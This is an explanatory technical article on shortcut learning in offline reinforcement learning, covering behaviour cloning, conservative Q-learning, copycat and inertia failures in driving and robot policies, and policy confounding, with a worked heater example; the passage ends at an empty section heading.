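# Shortcut learning in offline reinforcement learning, and tests of whether a policy generalises beyond its logs

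## Learning a policy from a fixed log

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed *log* of past observations, actions and rewards, without trying out actions while it learns. The program learns a *policy*, a rule that maps what it has observed to an action. Shortcut learning happens when the policy fits the log by relying on a correlation that breaks once the policy makes the decisions itself.

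People learn policies from logs when experimenting is too expensive or could hurt someone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives health care as an example, since treatment histories of real patients exist but letting a half-trained policy treat a patient is unacceptable. It also names driving, where exploration is dangerous, and customer dialogue, where every trial needs a live human. Industrial control is similar, because a plant's operators have years of records but are reluctant to let a learning program try valves at random. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) remarks that in such settings it is often better to have a human operator or a carefully monitored program collect the data. These operators and programs act in regular ways, so the log contains patterns in their behaviour as well as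 facts about the system.

### States, histories and returns

The standard model of the problem is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s_t, a_t)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step, the policy picks an action based on the current state, and the system gives a reward and moves to the next state. The *state* contains everything about the past that helps predict the next state and the reward for every action.

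The *return* from step $t$ is the discounted sum of rewards from there on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

In most real systems the policy sees only an observation $o_t$ that reveals part of the state, which makes the problem *partially observed*. For example, a single camera frame shows where a car is but not how fast it is going. To compensate, the policy can use the *history* $h_t = (o_1, \dots, o_t, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$, which contains the observations and past actions available at that step. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the probability distribution over hidden states given the history contains everything an optimal policy needs, but computing it is intractable in general. Practical systems therefore feed recent history into a neural network that learns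 to extract the relevant information.

That history should include past actions because they affect how to interpret an observation. The meaning of a blood pressure reading depends on whether the doctor gave a drug an hour earlier. But past actions also allow the previous-action shortcut, in which a policy repeats its last action instead of working out the state.

The *logging policy*, written $\pi_\beta$ and often called the "behaviour policy" in the literature, is the controller, person or program that chose the actions in the log. The *logged process* includes the logging policy, the environment and the choice of what to record. *Coverage* is the degree to which the log contains the situations and actions that the new policy will encounter.

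### Copying the logged actions

The simplest way to get a policy out of a log is *behaviour cloning*, which treats the log as a set of labelled examples. The input is the history, the label is the action that the logging policy took, and training minimises

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid h)\big],$$

where $D$ is the log and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to action $a$ after history $h$. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, squared error usually takes the place of the logarithm. Rewards appear nowhere in the formula, so the method can only be as good as the behaviour it copies.

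The loss is averaged over situations that the logging policy reached. The new policy will reach others, and this leads to *compounding error*. Levine and colleagues set out the standard analysis, which goes back to work by Stéphane Ross and co-authors. Suppose that the log contains the optimal action at every step, and that the cloned policy errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of situations drawn from the same distribution. In a run of $H$ steps, the policy has $H$ chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about $\varepsilon$. That mistake may take it to a situation the log doesn't cover, where nothing limits its error rate, and it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. One mistake can therefore lead to as many as $H$, so the best general bound on the expected number grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. If an expert instead labels the states that the learned policy visits, and the policy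 trains on those, the bound falls to $H\varepsilon$.

With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the linear bound is about one mistake, while the quadratic bound is 100, a mistake at every step, and so guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and a policy will do much better in a system where it can easily recover from small mistakes.

### Learning values from logged rewards

A learner that uses the rewards can hope to beat the logging policy. *Q-learning*, the best-known method, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. (Under partial observability the history stands in for $s$.) The true values satisfy the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Training turns this equation into a regression. For each logged step $(s, a, r, s')$ the learner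 computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

and adjusts $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ to reduce the squared difference from $y$. The finished policy takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The maximum causes the problem because it ranges over every possible action in $s'$, including actions that the log does not contain there. The network's values for those actions are extrapolations that were never corrected against data. Suppose $s'$ has ten possible actions, each truly worth 5, and the log contains one of them. The network values the logged action correctly and misjudges each of the other nine by 2, up or down independently and with equal chance. The errors average out to zero, but the maximum is 7 unless all nine are too low, which happens once in 512 times. The target is therefore nearly always too high by $2\gamma$. The inflated value then feeds into the target for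 the state before, so the error spreads backwards through the log.

If a learner that can act overestimates an action's value, it will soon try the action, receive a lower reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. Offline learning lacks this correction because the learner can't try actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues call the problem *extrapolation error*, and showed the damage it does on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents trained side by side with the same algorithm on the same data. The first agent chose the actions, and the second only learned from the results. The second agent did worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable while the first agent's stayed steady. In another experiment, an offline agent learned from a million steps of a trained expert's data and still failed. It soon moved to actions unlike the expert's, and the values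 it extrapolated for those actions kept rising.

More data of the same kind may not help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), Kumar, Fu and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot. The returns were negative while the value estimates were enormous and positive, and this gap persisted as they added samples. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that the existing algorithms, when trained on Atari logs from a single policy, scored below the policy that had collected the data.

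The usual cure is *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the log supports poorly. The standard example is the objective that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed. In its most common form the learner minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

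The last term is the ordinary Q-learning regression. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it mainly lowers the values of the actions currently rated highest. The subtracted term raises the values of actions in proportion to $\hat\pi_\beta$, their observed frequency in the log. The net downward pressure on an action's value is $\alpha$ times the difference between its softmax share, $e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$, and that frequency. An action with a very high estimated value that never appears in the log is therefore pushed down at full strength, while one that the logging policy always took is pushed up.

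Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data and for a large enough $\alpha$, a closely related form of the penalty keeps the estimate of the policy's value at or below its true value. This guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so estimates for individual actions that are common in the log can still be too high. Kumar and colleagues also point out that value training never queries states outside the log, although the finished policy may well reach such states in use. The penalty compares the current value estimates with the log, but it uses only how often each logged action occurs in each state, which doesn't show whether the action caused a good outcome.

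### Predicting actions as a sequence

A third family of methods drops the value function and treats the log as text to continue. The *decision transformer*, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced, uses the type of network behind language models. It represents a logged run as a sequence of tokens

$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$$

in which $\hat{R}_t$ is the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards that actually followed from step $t$ onwards. The network sees the last $K$ steps (30 in most of the Atari experiments) and learns to predict each action from the tokens before it. At test time there is no future to sum up, so the user supplies the return that they would like. After each step the program subtracts the reward received from that target and asks for the next action.

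The method did well on the benchmarks of its day. Chen and colleagues report an average score of 74.7 across nine simulated locomotion datasets, where 100 is expert performance, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. The method is known to be weaker in systems where chance plays a large part. Murphy notes that a run may have achieved its high return by luck, and a policy conditioned on the same return will copy that run's actions even if they usually lead to low returns.

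The most important feature of this method for the study of shortcuts is its similarity to behaviour cloning. It is still trained to predict the logged action, with the desired return as an extra input, and the previous action is in the input two tokens before the current state.

### What counts as a shortcut

The idea of a shortcut comes from work on image classifiers and language models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons are always in the other two, so either shape or location separates the classes. The network learned location, so it scored well on new pictures with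 the same layout but did no better than chance when the objects' positions changed.

Testing on new pictures from the same source could not have revealed this, because both rules get them right. A shortcut differs in this way from *overfitting*, where the learner memorises accidental details of its training examples and fails even on new examples from the same source.

In offline reinforcement learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the logged data because of a correlation that fails in use. A lack of data can cause failures that look much the same from outside. If the log contains no driving on icy roads, for example, the policy cannot learn from it what to do on ice, and adding records of such driving would help. A shortcut, however, can form even where data are plentiful, and more logs from the same process reproduce the same correlation. Geirhos and colleagues make this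 point about very large datasets, which still contain systematic biases.

The other type of failure is compounding error. Even a policy that attends to the right features will occasionally make mistakes, and these may lead it into states unlike those in its log. A policy that relies on a shortcut can fail even in a familiar state, once the cue no longer matches the state. In practice the two problems combine, because the shortcut causes the first mistakes and those mistakes then compound. But they need different fixes, and an engineer can't tell from a crash alone which one to make.

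Causal theory has a notation for the difference between observing and acting. The expression $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ in the cases where we *see* $X$ take the value $x$, along with whatever usually causes that value. The expression $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x))$ uses the *do-operator* and is the distribution $Y$ would have if we *set* $X$ to $x$ ourselves, cutting $X$ off from its usual causes.

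A log records what happened when someone else chose the actions, which may differ from what would happen if the learned policy chose them. For example, if a doctor's log shows that patients on a strong drug die more often, the likely reason is that she gave it to the sickest patients. Someone who assumes the drug caused the deaths will withhold it from the people who need it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

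An *open-loop test* gives the policy a series of logged histories and scores how well the action it proposes for each one matches the logged action. The proposed actions do not affect later inputs. A *closed-loop test* runs the policy in a simulator or on the real system, so its actions determine its later inputs.

If a driving policy brakes half a second late in an open-loop test, it loses a few points for those frames, but the next frame still shows the car where the human driver had put it, at a safe distance. In a closed-loop test, the next frame shows the car ahead getting closer. The action history in the policy's input also comes from the logging policy in an open-loop test, so a policy that relies on the last action is given a competent driver's action. In a closed-loop test, it is given its own.

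Open-loop tests are easy to run and need only the log. Closed-loop tests need either a trustworthy simulator or permission to let the policy act, which is hard to get where people rely on logs because acting is dangerous. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return without running it, using data that another policy collected, but it relies on assumptions about coverage and about what the log leaves out.

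## How the previous action comes to stand in for the state

A competent controller repeats an action while the conditions that call for it last. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a tenth of a second ago, and a boiler that is on now was probably on a minute ago. In most logs, the previous action therefore predicts the next one well, even where it has no influence on that choice. An invented heating system with two settings shows when a learner will prefer the previous action to a direct measurement.

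### A heater with two inputs

Suppose a building's demand for heat is either low or high and switches with probability 0.05 at each step. The logging controller measures the demand exactly and always sets the heater to match it. The learner receives only the previous action and a sensor reading of the demand that is right 90% of the time.

In the log, the previous action always matches the previous demand, and demand stays the same in 95% of steps. Copying the previous action therefore predicts the logged action with 95% accuracy, while following the sensor gets 90%.

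Combining the two inputs doesn't improve on copying the previous action. When the inputs agree, both rules give the same answer. Suppose the previous action was low and the sensor now reads high. Either demand has just risen and the sensor is right (probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045), or demand is still low and the sensor is wrong (probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095). Unchanged demand is about twice as likely, so the best guess is still to copy. The most accurate predictor based on these two inputs therefore ignores the sensor. Behaviour cloning on an unlimited log will find this predictor, and a policy that always takes the most probable action will copy at every step.

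Once this policy runs the heater, the previous action is its own. It repeats its first action for ever. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the action is right after $k$ steps, given that it was right at the start. At each step a right setting stays right with probability 0.95 and a wrong one becomes right with probability 0.05, so

$$p_{k+1} = 0.95\,p_k + 0.05\,(1-p_k) = 0.05 + 0.9\,p_k .$$

The gap between $p_k$ and one half shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, which gives

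$$p_k = 0.5\,(1 + 0.9^k).$$

Under the copying rule, the heater is right with probability 0.95 after one step, 0.67 after ten and 0.56 after twenty, and this probability approaches 0.5 in the long run. A policy that follows the sensor stays at 0.90. Although the copying rule scores five points higher than this policy on the log, it eventually does forty points worse in use.

In the log, $P(\text{demand high} \mid \text{previous action high})$ is 0.95, because the controller chose that action to fit the demand. If someone instead sets the previous action without looking at the demand, the probability is written with the do-operator as $P(\text{demand high} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{previous action high}))$. It is 0.5, since heating has no effect on demand in this system. The sensor is 90% accurate whoever chooses the actions.

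A policy can also sample its actions from the probabilities it has learned. It would then follow the sensor in about a third of disagreements, so it wouldn't stay stuck forever. In the long run it would match demand about 82% of the time, which is still worse than using the sensor alone.

Collecting more of the same data changes none of these numbers, and recording more often increases the shortcut's advantage over the sensor. If the log had ten times as many steps per hour, demand would switch with a probability of roughly 0.005 per step. Copying would then score 99.5%, while the sensor would still score 90%.

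### How much exploration breaks the link

The copying rule works on the log because the controller never makes a mistake. Suppose that in a fraction $e$ of steps the controller ignores the demand and picks one of the two settings at random. Half of those picks are right by luck, so the previous action matched the previous demand with probability $1 - e/2$. Copying it now matches the current demand with probability

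$$0.95\left(1-\tfrac{e}{2}\right) + 0.05\cdot\tfrac{e}{2} = 0.95 - 0.45\,e .$$

This falls below the sensor's 0.90 once $e$ exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. The random picks also make the current logged action harder to predict, but they affect both rules alike, so they don't change which rule predicts better.

Above the threshold, the best predictor follows the sensor, and the deployed policy is right 90% of the time. Below it, the best predictor still copies the previous action. With 10% random actions, for example, copying predicts the action correctly 90.5% of the time, and the deployed policy is as stuck as it was with no exploration. A small amount of exploration may therefore not help, at least for a policy that always takes the most probable action.

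For a switching probability $p$ and a sensor accuracy $q$, the threshold is

$$e^* = \frac{2\,(1-p-q)}{1-2p}.$$

With a sensor that is only 80% accurate, a third of the logged actions would have to be random. Recording ten times as often with the original sensor raises the required share to about 19%. Exploration also makes the controller set the heater wrongly, in one step out of eighteen at $e = 1/9$, which may be acceptable in an office but not in an intensive care unit.

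### When more input makes a policy worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the data, but the first learns to brake when the light is on, so on the road it doesn't start braking when it should. The second has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

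They then tested the effect on five standard control tasks: MountainCar (in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill), the Hopper robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained networks with the same architecture on two versions of the same demonstrations. In the "confounded" version, the input included the previous action, as an extra number for MountainCar and Hopper and as a symbol drawn on the screen for the Atari games. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the number, and the game images had no symbol.

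All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. The original policies approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while the confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the original policy did, but played worse.

The experimenters added these cues themselves. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving study by Dequan Wang and co-authors, who trained policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without the car's past positions as input.

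| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the demonstrations better than the one without history, but drove little more than half as far. The collision counts vary widely, and the comparison doesn't identify what the network took from the history. It does show that a policy can predict held-out data better than another and still drive worse.

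Statistical tests on the log can fail to identify the harmful input, as de Haan and colleagues found on MountainCar. Their inputs were the previous action, which doesn't cause the expert's current action, and two state variables, which do. They first measured mutual information, the number of bits that an input reveals about the current action. The two causes scored 0.377 and 0.707, and the previous action scored 0.654, so correlation alone would rank the false cue above a real cause. The usual refinement is to measure what each input adds once the preceding state and action are known. All three scores then fell below 0.03 bits, and a standard causal discovery algorithm would conclude that none of the inputs matters. This happens because MountainCar is deterministic, so the current state adds no information once the preceding state and action are known.

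### Finding the right inputs by intervention

Since the log couldn't settle the question, de Haan and colleagues proposed to settle it by acting. Their method has two steps.

In the first, they train one network to behave like many policies. For $n$ input variables, a mask $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones specifies which variables the policy may use. Each training step draws a random mask, multiplies the inputs by it, and gives the network both the masked inputs and the mask. The finished network contains a policy $\pi_G$ for each of the $2^n$ masks.

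The second step searches for the best mask. The program runs $\pi_G$ for an episode, records the total reward, and fits a linear regression that estimates how much each input raises or lowers the reward. It then draws the next mask, favouring inputs that seem to help, and repeats. If an expert is available, the program can instead collect the states in which the masked policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and keep the mask that best fits the answers.

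The heater has two inputs, the sensor and the previous action, so there are four masks, one for each combination of inputs. The policy given only the sensor is right 90% of the time. The other three are right half the time in the long run, because the two given the previous action repeat it and the one with no inputs guesses. Averaged over the masks, access to the sensor raises accuracy by 20 percentage points and access to the previous action lowers it by 20. The regression therefore selects the sensor alone, although the previous action was the better predictor in the log.

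On MountainCar and Hopper, the search identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. A rival method that trains a policy to match the expert's whole trajectories needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 variables. The search then did as well as the uncontaminated policy with the same compression on Pong and UpNDown, and better than the confounded policy on Enduro. Expert queries worked on MountainCar and Hopper but failed on the games.

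The method needs inputs that separate the cue from the state. When de Haan and colleagues used a fixed rotation to mix MountainCar's three inputs, so that each new input contained some of all three, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with test runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The test runs are a larger obstacle for offline learning. Tens of episodes are easy to run in a simulator, but on a real car, in some of them the car would brake only if it was already braking.

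### Feedback and the three regimes

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that the failures de Haan reported occur, but dispute that confounding causes them. They point out that a confounder, in the strict sense, is an unobserved common cause, and that de Haan's experiments have none because the data include the preceding state and action. With unlimited data covering every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the expert, behaviour cloning would learn the right rule even with the previous action among its inputs.

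Spencer and colleagues attribute the problem to *feedback*. The policy's last action affects its next input, either directly, because the action is an input, or through the system, because the action changed the state. If a driving policy brakes by mistake, "braking" becomes part of its next input, and in the log that input is nearly always followed by more braking, so the policy tends to keep braking. They treat this as a case of *covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs a model receives in training and those it receives in use. A learner with limited data or limited capacity must make errors somewhere, and it makes them where they add least to its total error on the log, at the rare moments when the action should change. A policy that misses one of these changes will then spend a long time in the states that follow from the mistake.

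They distinguish three regimes by how well the policy can represent the expert and whether the expert's data include the states that the policy will reach. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's error rate on the expert's states, $H$ the number of steps in a run, and $u$ the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert acts from then on. Let $C$ be the largest ratio, across states, of the policy's visit frequency to the expert's.

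| Regime | Can the policy represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the states the policy reaches? | Bound on behaviour cloning's extra cost | What removes the compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed for the argument | Falls to zero with $\varepsilon$ | More data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, so $C$ is finite | The smaller of $HCu\varepsilon$ and $H^2\varepsilon$ | A simulator and the existing log |
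| Hard | No | No | $H^2\varepsilon$ | Asking the expert about new states |

More data of the same kind eliminates the error only in the Easy regime. The analysis of the other two regimes already assumes an unlimited log, so their errors remain however much of the same data is added. But data in which the expert sometimes makes mistakes and recovers from them can help, because the log then contains more of the states that a faulty policy reaches, which lowers $C$.

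The heater fits the Goldilocks regime because the learner can't observe the demand, but every combination of demand and previous action occurs in the log. The copying policy errs on 5% of logged steps, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$. All its errors are on steps where the previous action differs from the current demand. These make up 5% of the log but, in the long run, half of the steps when the policy runs the heater, so $C = 10$. A wrong setting adds one error, so $u = 1$. The bound is therefore $0.5H$, or errors on half the steps, which equals the copying policy's long-run error rate.

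For this regime, Spencer and colleagues propose running the current policy in a simulator, measuring how often it reaches each state, weighting the logged examples of that state accordingly, then retraining and repeating. If the weights are accurate, the bound falls to $Hu\varepsilon$. In the heating system, the rare steps after a change in demand would get ten times their normal weight. The previous action would then match demand only half the time in the weighted log, so the learner would switch to the sensor. It would keep using the sensor when the procedure repeats, because a sensor-following policy's previous action matches the current demand 86% of the time, compared with 90% for the sensor.

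This correction requires data on demand. If the log contains only sensor readings and previous actions, the learner can give more weight to all the steps where the reading and the previous action disagree, but copying the previous action is right in two thirds of those steps regardless of their weight. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that a truly unobserved cause can ruin a policy even with unlimited data. Demand is such a cause here, because the logging controller acted on it but the log does not record it.

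Spencer and colleagues also reran standard benchmarks and found that including the previous action usually did little harm. With 25 expert runs, behaviour cloning on MountainCar scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, against −99.6 for the expert. Scores on three other tasks barely changed, and the score on a fourth was perfect with or without it. Two simulated robots did worse with the previous action. The four-legged Ant's score fell from 3,353 to 2,919 and the two-legged Walker2d's from 5,349 to 4,451, though both scores varied a great deal between runs. Spencer and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to weaker optimisation and less suitable networks.

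The two sets of results conflict less than the argument about causality suggests. De Haan and colleagues had also found that more demonstrations could close part of the gap, as expected of a problem in the Easy regime. In these benchmarks the current observation contains the full state, so a well-trained network does not need the previous action. By contrast, the heater's sensor is too noisy to reveal the full state, and a driver's camera captures only part of it. Spencer and colleagues say that the benchmarks are too simple to show the compounding errors seen in real robots, so they could not use them to show that their reweighting improves on behaviour cloning.

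### The car that will not start again

The best-documented case in driving is the *inertia problem*, which Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their policy receives a camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. It needs the speed because the same view of the road may call for braking at 50 km/h and accelerating at 10 km/h. But a car stopped at a red light in the log is almost always still stopped in the next frame. If it waits 30 seconds and the log has ten frames per second, a policy that never accelerates from zero speed is right on about 299 of the 300 frames. The network can learn from this that a stationary car should stay stationary, and in use it stops at a red light and doesn't move off when the light turns green.

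Codevilla and colleagues trained policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a scripted expert. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the policies trained on 10 hours were the most successful. They explain that ordinary driving consists mostly of a few simple behaviours, so additional hours contain many more examples of these but few new reactions to rare events. They had already added noise to the expert's controls in the logs, but this evidently wasn't enough to stop the policies from learning to stay still whenever the car was stationary.

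The same log can produce a policy with a severe shortcut or a mild one, depending on chance in training. Two of their policies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. One had more collisions, and the other tended to stop when there was no hazard and then run out of time.

As a remedy, they had the network also estimate the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to learn visual signs of how fast the car should be going. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still failed to start moving.

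Counting only stalled cars can also mislead, because a policy can avoid stalling by never stopping. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) therefore added the rate of collisions with other cars to the rate of inertia failures when they compared policies in the same simulator.

### How the last action leaks into other inputs

Even when the previous action is removed from a policy's input as a precaution, the policy can often reconstruct it from the remaining inputs. The inertia problem in driving arises this way. The previous action isn't an input, but the policy can infer it from speed, because a car that is standing still has probably just been braking.

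Suppose that a robot's action sets its velocity, and that the input contains its position in the last two frames. Then

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + a_{t-1}\,\Delta t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - x_{t-1}}{\Delta t},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between frames. The network only has to subtract one position from the other. If the action is a force, it changes the velocity, and three frames are enough. In the heating system, two successive room temperatures would reveal whether the heater had been on. The same frames also show how fast things are moving, which is why designers include them, and Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, who named the copycat problem, found that a second frame improved the scores of five of six simulated robots even though the policies copied.

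In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone policy that relied on its previous command and made almost no use of the camera image or the goal. The policy learned by behaviour cloning to fly a simulated quadrotor through forests, using about 5.5 million frames from an expert with privileged information. Its actions were velocity commands, and its inputs included the last command. On held-out expert frames the median error of the first command was 0.02 m/s, yet the policy completed none of its 60 missions. When Lee replaced the last command in the input with one from another frame, the policy's output changed by a median of 0.85 m/s. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01 m/s.

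Lee then withheld the last command, and the policy copied the measured velocity instead. This drone reacts to a command after 0.24 seconds and then approaches the commanded velocity with a lag of half a second, so its measured velocity is a slightly delayed and smoothed copy of its recent commands. A pilot also needs to know the velocity. Lee ran the experiment only in simulation, with one training run per recipe, but the policy failed completely despite the size of the dataset.

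Long histories can mislead a policy in ways that don't involve copying. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit code on a set of buttons, which required it to remember how many it had pressed. The policy saw past images but not past actions. They then added a training task that forced the network to work out the number of presses from its history. Its count became more accurate on new expert runs, but on the robot's own runs accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. Mark and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and experts produce only a narrow selection of them, without the fumbles and repeated attempts of a learned policy.

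They also found that when the policy predicted a long *chunk* of future actions at once, history did less damage than earlier work had reported. With chunks of 50 actions, the error in recovering the number of presses was 2.9 times as large on the robot's own runs as on expert runs, compared with 7.2 times for chunks of 10. The reason may be that the last action is a poor guess at what to do 50 steps later. Longer chunks wouldn't help with the heater, where the sensor and the previous action lose predictive value at the same rate, so the previous action remains the better predictor at any chunk length.

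Two other findings suggest that copying the previous action does not explain every failure of policies that use history. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that successive actions in some modern robot policies depend on one another too weakly, which is the opposite fault, and trains the policies to predict past actions as well as future ones. *MOON* (2026) studies robots that follow verbal directions through buildings and keep to their course after a wrong turn. Most of the harm from their visual history remained when the past images were replaced with copies of the current frame or with noise. Neither substitute contains information about the last action, so most of that harm can't come from copying it.

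## How a settled logging policy makes needed information look redundant

The learner in the heating example relied on an input it should have ignored, but a regular policy can also lead a learner to ignore an input it needs. If a policy always behaves in the same way, it reaches each situation by the same route, so the learner can infer from the situation facts that it would otherwise have to remember or check. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*, meaning a correlation between variables that exists only because the agent follows a particular policy.

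### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small grid maze with an upper and a lower route. A green or purple signal, visible only at the start, indicates which of two goals at the far end is correct. The reward is +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its location, and its input includes past observations, so it can still use the signal later.

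An agent that wandered at random would need the signal until the end. An optimal policy moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then takes the shortest path to the matching goal. An agent on the upper route must therefore have seen green, so it can choose every later action from its location alone and still earn the maximum return. This works only if the routes for the two signals stay apart, and an agent that took the maze's equally short but overlapping routes would still need the signal.

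Suau and colleagues tested the trained agents by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which makes an agent slip between the upper and lower routes. An agent that uses its location to choose a goal then heads for the wrong one. It could also have crossed between the routes in the original maze, but it stopped doing so once it settled on its preferred paths. *Out-of-trajectory generalisation* is success on such paths, which are possible in the same environment but which the agent did not follow in training.

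Suau and colleagues also give the example of an office robot that takes a corridor to fetch coffee and goes to the printer room to make copies. When someone blocks the corridor, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and returns with copies instead of coffee. A wet floor would be a different kind of test, because the robot has never driven on one.

Researchers had noticed this loophole before it had a name. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a T-maze that holds the player back for a while after showing the cue, so that the player can't use its position to remember the cue.

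### Which variables a policy needs

The theory treats a state as a set of variables, which in the maze are all the locations, signals and actions so far. A *state representation* $\Phi$ keeps some of these variables and discards the rest. It is *Markov* if what it keeps is enough to predict rewards and transitions in every state:

$$R(s,a)=R(\Phi(s),a), \qquad \sum_{s':\,\Phi(s')=z} T(s' \mid s,a)=P(z \mid \Phi(s),a).$$

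Here $z$ is any value the representation can take at the next step, and the sum is the total probability of the next states that $\Phi$ reduces to $z$. A Markov representation is *minimal* if removing any of its variables would break these conditions. In the maze, the minimal representation is the initial signal and the current location. Location alone is not Markov because arriving at the green goal may earn +1 or −1.

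A representation is *$\pi$-Markov* if it meets the same conditions, but only for the states policy $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes there. Under the best policy, location alone is $\pi$-Markov from the first move onwards. An agent that never moves needs no variables, since its location and reward never change. Suau and colleagues prove that a $\pi$-Markov representation never has to include more variables than a minimal Markov one, and sometimes needs fewer.

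Their Definition 9 uses the do-operator to state when the policy is responsible for the difference. A policy $\pi$ confounds a representation $\Phi$ if, for some states and actions,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s_t),a_t) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)),a_t)$$

or

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \Phi(s_t),a_t) \neq \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)),a_t).$$

The left-hand sides describe what happens when $\pi$ brings the agent to a situation. The right-hand sides describe what happens when someone places the agent there, in any state that looks the same under $\Phi$, including those that $\pi$ never visits. For example, the reward at the green goal is +1 when the best policy brings the agent there, but it can be +1 or −1, depending on the signal, when someone places the agent there.

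By Theorem 1, if a $\pi$-Markov representation leaves out a variable that the minimal representation contains, then $\pi$ confounds that $\pi$-Markov representation. The proof is by contradiction, and the maze illustrates it. Suppose the policy did not confound location. Placing the agent at the green goal would then earn the same reward as arriving there under the best policy, which is +1, even after a purple signal. The same would have to hold for every other location and every transition, so location alone would predict rewards and transitions everywhere. Location would then be Markov without the signal, which is impossible because the minimal representation contains no variable that it can do without. The theorem shows that dropping the signal is safe on the policy's own paths and unsafe elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a learner will drop it.

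### Irrelevant variables that replace needed ones

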